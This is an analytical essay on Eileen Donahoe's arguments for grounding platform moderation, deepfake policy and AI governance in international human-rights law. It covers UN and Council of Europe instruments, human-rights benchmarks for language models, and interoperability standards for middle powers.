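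The objection about lawful posts is sound, though the German fines were for systematic failures in handling complaints, not for single mistakes. Donahoe wants platforms to remove criminal speech when a court orders it, and to be held accountable when their algorithms push material at users to profit from their attention. The essay is vague about what better algorithms would do. They should "simultaneously optimize for freedom, security, and democratic accountability", but an engineer cannot optimise for all three without deciding how much of one to give up for another.

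In *For election hackers, Deepfake technology is a new and even more dangerous tool* (December 2018), Donahoe and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, warned about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. They predicted that by the 2020 presidential election anyone with a little technical knowledge would probably be able to make a video of any person saying anything. The prediction was a few years early. The misleading videos of 2020 were mostly crude edits, but in January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

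They proposed using software to find flaws in manipulated video, and adding watermarks and other data to authentic video to reveal tampering. They also called for more research by the platforms and for public education. They wanted AI to "identify and stop" deepfakes before they spread. But a detector can only establish that a video is fake, not that it is meant to deceive. Software that blocked every fake would also block satire and would automatically remove lawful speech, as Donahoe had feared the German law would.

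By 2020 Donahoe was asking platforms to do more. Her full argument is in *The Rights and Responsibilities of Internet Platforms* (The American Interest, 2020), with a shorter version in *Internet platforms should exercise their own free expression to protect democracy* (The Hill). Twitter had just put fact-check labels on President Trump's claims about postal voting, and Trump had responded with an executive order that called platforms a modern public square. Joe Biden wanted Facebook to act more firmly against election disinformation.

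Donahoe argues that free expression includes the freedom to receive information and form opinions, as Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides. Disinformation can therefore damage the free expression of the people who read it. Article 25 of the Covenant protects the right to vote and take part in public affairs. She also argues that platforms exercise their own free expression when they write rules, attach labels and rank posts. A politician has no right to have an algorithm promote a post. The state should require platforms to be open about these decisions and should not threaten companies that make them in defence of democracy.

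### Are these positions consistent?

Donahoe's view of the state's role changed little between 2017 and 2020. In both years, she opposed government pressure on platforms about which lawful posts to carry, and wanted more accountability for how algorithms distribute them.

Donahoe's view of the companies changed between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 she wrote that platforms "function as the public square" and worried about private firms deciding what was criminal. Three years later she rejected the comparison with an American public square and wanted the same firms to act against political falsehoods that broke no law. That is harder than recognising crimes, which are at least defined by statute, because no statute defines how much falsehood an election can withstand.

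The platforms' claim to their own right to free expression also raises a legal difficulty. Donahoe tells companies to look to the Covenant rather than the First Amendment, which limits the American government but not private firms. But the Covenant gives its rights to individuals. A company's right to speak through its moderation rules comes mainly from American constitutional law, which she wants platforms to stop applying to their users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court treated the curation of a platform's main feed as protected expression. That supports Donahoe's 2020 argument but makes her 2017 demand for accountability harder to satisfy, because an American law that regulates how feeds rank posts may now count as a restriction on speech.

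Donahoe argues for voluntary action by companies against disinformation, but a company acting voluntarily can stop at any time, and her argument gives users no way to challenge that decision. In January 2025, for example, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and presented the change as a return to free expression.

### How much international law can tell a moderator

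By the early 2020s, many academics and campaigners wanted platforms to base their rules on human-rights law. Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, identifies a 2018 report by the UN's expert on free expression as the turning point. The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, asks why companies so intent on growth were quick to welcome law that its advocates expected to constrain them. She objects that the law leaves most of the hard questions in content moderation open, so a platform can adopt its vocabulary, gain some legitimacy and go on doing much as it likes.

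One of Donahoe's own examples shows how human-rights standards can leave a moderation decision open. In 2020 Trump posted the words "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter left the post up behind a warning that it glorified violence. Facebook left it alone after Mark Zuckerberg personally judged that it did not incite violence. Human-rights law offers a method for such cases in the Rabat Plan of Action, guidance from a series of UN expert workshops. Under it, decision-makers consider the context, the speaker's position, the intent, the content, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm. A post by a president with tens of millions of followers during riots scores high on several of these factors. But two conscientious moderators could still disagree about intent and likelihood, and so about whether to remove, label or leave the post.

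The law gives firmer guidance on other posts. If someone publishes the wrong date for an election, removing the post protects the right to vote and barely limits the speaker's freedom of expression. The law also gives users good grounds to demand published rules, reasons for a removal and an appeal. So douek's objection is stronger against using international law to decide which posts stay up than against using it to improve how companies decide. Donahoe relies on the first, more ambitious use in her 2020 essays, because she asks platforms to judge when false political speech damages democracy enough to justify action.

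### Testing language models against the UDHR

In 2026 several research groups, none of which included Donahoe, tried to adapt human-rights law for training or testing AI models.

*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (2026), by Google employees Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, describes an experiment with 100 simulated cases in which an AI agent had failed at a task. Two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, judged each failure under two sets of categories. One set came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and core human-rights principles. The other, AIR 2024, combines safety rules from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines. The researchers also told the models to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm was reversible, much as a human-rights assessor would.

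In one case, a user asked an agent whether a new surgical suture could be patented. The agent missed an earlier description in a Japanese manual and wrongly said yes. Feedback based on AIR 2024 concerned liability and suggested adding disclaimers, calling the findings preliminary and referring the user to a patent attorney. Feedback based on the human-rights categories concerned patients who might lose affordable access to the suture. It suggested consulting clinical as well as legal experts and considering licences that would protect access in poor countries.

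The human-rights feedback does differ in covering people the agent never dealt with. But neither set of suggestions would have led to the Japanese manual, and an inventor who wanted a competent search might not welcome advice on humanitarian licensing. The experiment compares how two models explain failures. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for training. They do not report that an agent trained on such feedback behaves better.

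In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) cite Donahoe and Metzger among the advocates of a human-rights approach and test what AI models say about rights. They asked each of four models 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then labelled the 4,496 answers by hand.

| Model | Aligned with the UDHR | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73.1% | 11.2% |
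| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.4% | 42.1% |
| Fanar 2 (Qatar) | 50.3% | 10.2% |

The remaining answers were partly aligned or impossible to assess, including an eighth of Fanar's. Open rejection of a right was rare, and arguments for limiting it on grounds of efficiency, security or science were more common. Raad and colleagues wrote the questions to stress-test the models, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users get such answers.

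The answer key is also open to dispute, since the two annotators had written the questions themselves. They marked Grok and Gemini as misaligned for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible public death threats, reasoning that Article 9 explicitly forbids detention for anticipated conduct. But Article 9 forbids only "arbitrary arrest, detention or exile", and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. Some of the measured misalignment is therefore disagreement with the annotators about what the UDHR requires.

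In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, translated them for a total of 1,152 across eight languages, and scored eleven models' responses from 1 (strongly reject the limit) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Models accepted limits on economic and social rights more readily than on civil and political ones, and were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. When told to champion government authority, Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 2.4.

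Models also endorsed more limits during natural disasters. This may be justified, because a restriction that is unlawful in normal times can be lawful in an emergency, as Donahoe argued about contact tracing. The differences between languages are harder to defend, since describing the same government act in another language should not make it more acceptable.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply human rights law correctly. Human-rights lawyers and practitioners checked its scenarios about the right to water, which required models to identify the issue, recall the rule, apply it and propose a remedy. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50 to 57% overall. On questions with fixed answers, they did worst at detecting that someone had breached an obligation. Google's proposal relies on models to make that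 judgement during training, so a developer who adopted it would first need models that are much better at recognising violations.

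## Human rights in AI diplomacy, treaties and technical standards

Donahoe also has a geopolitical reason for wanting governments to rely on human-rights law. In articles from 2020 and 2021, she describes a contest between democratic and authoritarian models of digital society and concludes that democracies must defend existing norms together before the authoritarian model becomes the usual one.

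### The contest with digital authoritarianism

Digital authoritarianism, as Donahoe uses the term, is a model of government that uses technology to control citizens and secure the state. China is the main example. Donahoe (2021), in *The Digital Technology Agenda at the Summit for Democracy*, lists constant surveillance, algorithms that filter what people read, and AI that scores citizens' reputations. Reputation scoring is the weakest example, since China's "social credit" schemes have mostly consisted of blacklists and local pilots that use little AI. Donahoe also describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign. In 2021 a Chinese official headed the International Telecommunication Union, Chinese participants had "flooded" the engineers' initiative on AI ethics, and China had gathered support at the Human Rights Council for its use of technology against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

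Democracy Digest's *System Rivalry* summarises a related essay in which Donahoe argues that domestic practice, international norms and technical standards reinforce one another. If a government buys a city-wide camera network from a Chinese supplier, its police may come to depend on the network and local firms may build products that fit it. When a UN body debates facial recognition, the government then has a reason to defend what it already does. Protesting one abuse or banning the export of one component would change little, so Donahoe wants democracies to address all three areas at once.

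The 2021 article turns this into a programme for a summit President Biden was planning. Democracies would pass privacy laws, require transparency from platforms and assess their own uses of technology. They would also invest jointly in semiconductors, 5G, AI and quantum computing, control exports of repressive technology, and coordinate on technical standards. Donahoe criticises democracies too, including India for its frequent internet shutdowns and, again, Germany for its social media law. Governments that intrude on privacy are supposed to show that the intrusion is legal, necessary and proportionate, but "this analysis is not being done".

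Donahoe especially wanted the United States and Europe to settle their differences. *Heal the Transatlantic Technology Policy Rift to Combat China's Digital Authoritarian Model* (January 2021), which she wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, calls in its summary line for EU partners to resist "digital sovereignty". But part of that rift came from human-rights law. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not give Europeans adequate protection. The judges were enforcing the right to privacy against an ally, so maintaining a united front can conflict with respecting rights.

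The talk of rivalry can also make universal rights look like one bloc's foreign policy. The 2019 essay bases the authority of human-rights law on the assent of nearly every government, including those that break it. In 2021 Donahoe wrote that influence over norms would stem "in substantial part, from dominance in technology". A government outside both camps could conclude that whoever dominates technology sets the rules, and so have less reason to see them as its own. Donahoe can answer that the law is the same for everyone and that democracies should start by obeying it, and the criticism of India and Germany supports that answer. The danger is greatest when diplomats repeat the talk of rivalry without the criticism of democracies.

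### What the US government did in 2024

As special envoy, Donahoe led the digital-freedom work of the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, whose other units handled cybersecurity and communications policy. The job was to win support for human rights online from other governments, companies and campaigners, and to counter digital authoritarianism. An envoy can persuade and coordinate but cannot regulate a company or commit another state. The US government took the steps described here while Donahoe held the post, and many officials worked on them.

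On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed. It repeats the formula of the 2012 internet resolution and extends it to the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to UN News (2024), it also calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is not binding. It also doesn't say who should decide which systems fail to comply, so a government that tracks a minority with facial recognition can support the resolution and say its own system complies.

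Alper (2024), in *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution. Less than a year earlier, China and India had dissociated themselves from a Human Rights Council resolution that called for AI systems to use data in line with human-rights law. China's delegate objected to "controversial content", according to the Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. The American text was probably easier to accept because it was mainly about sustainable development. In July 2024 the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The two rivals could evidently agree on general principles, much as they had in 2012.

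In Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, a group of civil society organisations argued that people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how international law applies to a new technology. No court can enforce the resolution's "refrain from or cease" clause, but a lawyer can quote it to a minister whose government co-sponsored the resolution.

In July 2024 the State Department published practical guidance, the *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Many companies already followed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The profile shows where human rights belong in each. For example, a company that sells face recognition to stadiums would decide under "govern" who is responsible for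 harm to people's rights. Under "map" it would identify whom the cameras affect, including protesters who gather outside. It would test error rates for different groups under "measure", then fix the problems or decline the sale under "manage".

The profile was a sensible way to reach engineers who had never read a UN treaty. But it is voluntary, and a later administration can abandon it or change the framework it is based on. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

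The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates diplomacy on human rights online, concentrated on what governments do with AI themselves. Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced its statement in New York on 23 September 2024. As the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* summarises it, governments should:

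- respect their international obligations;
- assess the impact of high-risk systems before using them;
- monitor high-impact systems in use;
- train the people who operate them;
- inform the public and respond to it;
- give people access to a remedy;
- buy safe and trustworthy products.

These steps supply much of what was missing from the national AI strategies that Donahoe's Stanford incubator helped review. The statement creates no legal duty, but governments can carry out most of it by instructing their own agencies. The White House budget office had given US agencies similar instructions that March. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 but kept impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight for high-impact systems, so administrations of both parties have supported these practices.

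Membership of the Freedom Online Coalition does not guarantee that a government will respect human rights. The Coalition's *FOC UNGA 79 Ministerial Side-Event* lists Georgia's first deputy foreign minister among the speakers at the launch, where member governments reaffirmed their commitment to AI governance based on human rights. Two years later, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on serious human rights violations in Georgia.

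### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike the UN resolution and the Coalition's statement, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty that can bind states. The Council, the 46-member organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, which had taken part in the negotiations as an observer, signed the same day.

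A party to the convention must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, lists dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination and data privacy among the convention's principles. Parties must also assess risks, consider whether to ban some uses, and provide remedies. If a court in one of these countries relied on a secret score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, the defendant should be able to get enough information to contest both the score and its use.

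The obligations are looser for other private companies. Each party must address the risks these companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. An intelligence agency's surveillance software can therefore be exempt. Government representatives at the Coalition's New York event overstated the convention's scope when they described it as a commitment to check all AI measures for their effect on rights.

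Donahoe and Metzger had warned that a newly negotiated framework would protect less than the existing one. These exemptions partly support their warning, even though most of the negotiating governments were democracies. But the convention leaves the older treaties in force, so a state that exempts its intelligence agency must still respect the right to privacy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

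The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. A government that has only signed, such as the United States, must not defeat the treaty's purpose but need not carry out its terms. The convention has no court of its own, and its parties report to a conference of their own representatives, so people who want a binding judgment must go to national courts or, in Europe, rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

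### Washington withdraws

In February 2025, President Trump ordered the United States not to take part in the Human Rights Council or seek election to it. The latest US term had already ended in December 2024. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups named the United States and Nicaragua for persistently refusing to cooperate with the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each country's human rights record. In January 2026, Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition.

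Other governments continued this work through the Freedom Online Coalition. Its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) goes further than its 2024 statement, which mainly concerned governments' own use of AI. The 2025 statement calls on states to encourage, and where appropriate require, companies to conduct human-rights due diligence. It also says that developers and users of AI should be able to show that they can switch a system off if it causes unforeseen harm, and that nobody should build, use or export systems that "can predictably be used to undermine human rights".

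The statement is much more cautious on enforcement and calls only for governments to "explore" legal frameworks with enforceable remedies. According to ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI*, 24 countries endorsed it, whereas the Coalition had 41 members the previous September. ICNL, a legal non-profit that helped shape the text, says speakers at the launch cited discriminatory welfare algorithms in the Netherlands, which co-leads the Coalition's work on AI.

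The UN General Assembly also set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments about how to govern it in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In July 2026 the General Assembly renewed Volker Türk's term as human-rights chief, despite American warnings reported in BSS's *Turk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings* (2026).

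Donahoe's 2021 plan relied on the United States to bring democracies together, and an election removed that support. The earlier legal argument is more durable, because a change of president does not cancel other countries' duties or those of the United States under treaties it has ratified, though it does make it harder to hold the United States to its own.

### The Human Rights Council's first AI resolution

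Türk opened the Council's September 2026 session with a speech in which, according to Stanciuc, he complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15 on the implications of AI for human rights, without a vote. It is the Council's first detailed resolution to deal only with AI. The Council had passed resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and Global Partners Digital (2023) reported that the sponsors of the 2023 text had chosen to focus on AI.

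Bangladesh led the drafting. According to bdnews24.com (2026), a Bangladeshi news site, the rest of the core group was Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. The group included neither the United States nor China, and it was not an alliance of democracies against authoritarian states. Its membership is good evidence for Donahoe's older claim that human-rights law has support well beyond the West. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored the text, far fewer than the 85 behind the 2012 internet resolution.

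Shany describes the contents in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI. A long preamble begins with existing law, including the two Covenants and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It then sets out how AI may affect people's rights. The benefits include better health care, education and research. The dangers include discrimination, loss of privacy, violence, poor working conditions and interference with free expression and public participation.

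The list of rights that Donahoe and Metzger drew up in 2019 omits some of the Council's concerns, including damage to the environment, languages with little data for training AI, and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. The resolution's preamble calls for technology transfer and access to open models. In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an article for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) stresses the resolution's demand that technical capacity not end up with a few actors. Access to AI matters as much as protection from it to many of the countries that Donahoe wants on the side of human rights.

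The resolution's 23 operative paragraphs set out the Council's decisions and requests. It affirms that international law applies to the design, development, use and governance of AI. Under the resolution, states should consider human rights when they write their own AI rules, take appropriate measures against harm, and take account of different national contexts and capacities. This last allowance is reasonable for a poor country without a laboratory to test medical software, but a government could also cite its "national context" to defend mass surveillance.

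Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. The civil society groups writing with ISHR praise the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and the environment. They regret that it does not cover AI-enabled surveillance and the freedoms of assembly and association more fully, and wanted stronger language on marginalised groups.

These gaps are serious for Donahoe's argument, because surveillance and the suppression of protest are central to digital authoritarianism. Egypt and Algeria both restrict protest tightly, which may partly explain the gaps. Like the 2012 internet resolution, the new text has the least content on the issues where governments disagree most. The older treaties still protect the right to assemble, so nobody has lost a legal claim. But those treaties will help an activist identified by police facial recognition more than the Council's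 new text on AI will.

The preamble's call for "meaningful human oversight" also leaves open whether people should have a right to deal with another human being, a question that interests Shany. An official might review every decision a welfare program makes without any applicant speaking to a person. That could satisfy a requirement of oversight, but not a right to human interaction. To guarantee such contact, governments may have to add to the existing list of rights, a step Donahoe and Metzger thought unnecessary.

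### Standards and the control of AI

Donahoe's most recent contribution, *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* (Donahoe and Komaitis, 2026), is about engineering and purchasing in "middle powers", countries with capable governments but without the scale to dominate AI markets. The article advises these countries to make sure they can inspect, govern and replace the AI they buy, instead of trying to build the most advanced models, which they are unlikely to achieve.

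Interoperability means that products from different makers work together through shared interfaces. In the earlier example, a city housing office uses an AI agent to rank families. If the vendor owns the connection between the agent and the city's databases, stores the records in its own format and keeps the logs, the office cannot change vendors without rebuilding the whole system, so it will probably tolerate a price rise or an unexplained change in the rankings. With open interfaces and portable data, the office could keep its databases and logs and connect a different model.

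Donahoe and Komaitis think the most important layer is orchestration, the software that decides which models, tools and databases an agent uses. Whoever controls it can log what the agent does and require a human to approve certain steps. They are encouraged that open protocols for connecting models to tools are moving under neutral management. They probably have in mind the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic gave to a foundation in December 2025.

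They want ministries to coordinate their work in standards bodies, governments to demand open interfaces and portability in public contracts, and regulators to set enforceable rules for logging, evaluation and human oversight. They also want governments to prepare their own data in formats that any model can use, and to pay for open-source orchestration software. Because a large AI company can ignore one small customer, they propose that neighbouring or like-minded countries form "interoperability blocs" with common standards and a combined market too big to ignore.

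The plan is practical, but switching is harder than the article suggests. Two models that fit the same interface can still produce different results for the same application, so the housing office would have to repeat its tests and its human-rights impact assessment before changing supplier. It would also need another good model to switch to. If only a few companies in two countries make the best models, open interfaces give a middle power some leverage but don't end its dependence. A bloc must also agree on its standards, and its members may have national suppliers to protect.

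The body of the article never mentions human rights. It also uses the language of sovereignty, which Donahoe treated with suspicion in 2021. But the Chinese "cyber sovereignty" that Donahoe rejected meant shutting out foreign platforms and criticism, while the new article uses the word to mean being able to choose and leave suppliers, and presents openness as the way to do so. In 2021 Donahoe had also named interoperability protocols as a diplomatic priority. Donahoe's advice to EU partners that year is harder to reconcile with the new article, because Europeans wanted digital sovereignty partly to depend less on American companies.

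On balance, the article adds practical measures to the earlier position. Logs, oversight and the ability to leave a supplier make the duties in human-rights law easier to carry out. For example, a government cannot give a wrongly rejected family a remedy if it can't see why the software rejected them, or can't stop using it. But the same measures would be equally useful to a repressive government. A security ministry could keep its database of faces and use open interfaces to replace a supplier that refused to identify protesters.

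The article also objects that imported models carry "foreign assumptions" about risk, accountability and social values. This is a fair complaint about a welfare program trained on data about another country's families, but as a general principle it comes close to claiming that each state may decide which values apply, a position Donahoe has opposed since 2012. In its 2025 statement, the Freedom Online Coalition avoids this problem by asking standards bodies to work with human-rights experts on interoperable standards that uphold human rights. A bloc that adopted the article's plan could write the same human-rights condition into its contracts and refuse to buy any system that failed a human-rights assessment, whichever country it came from.
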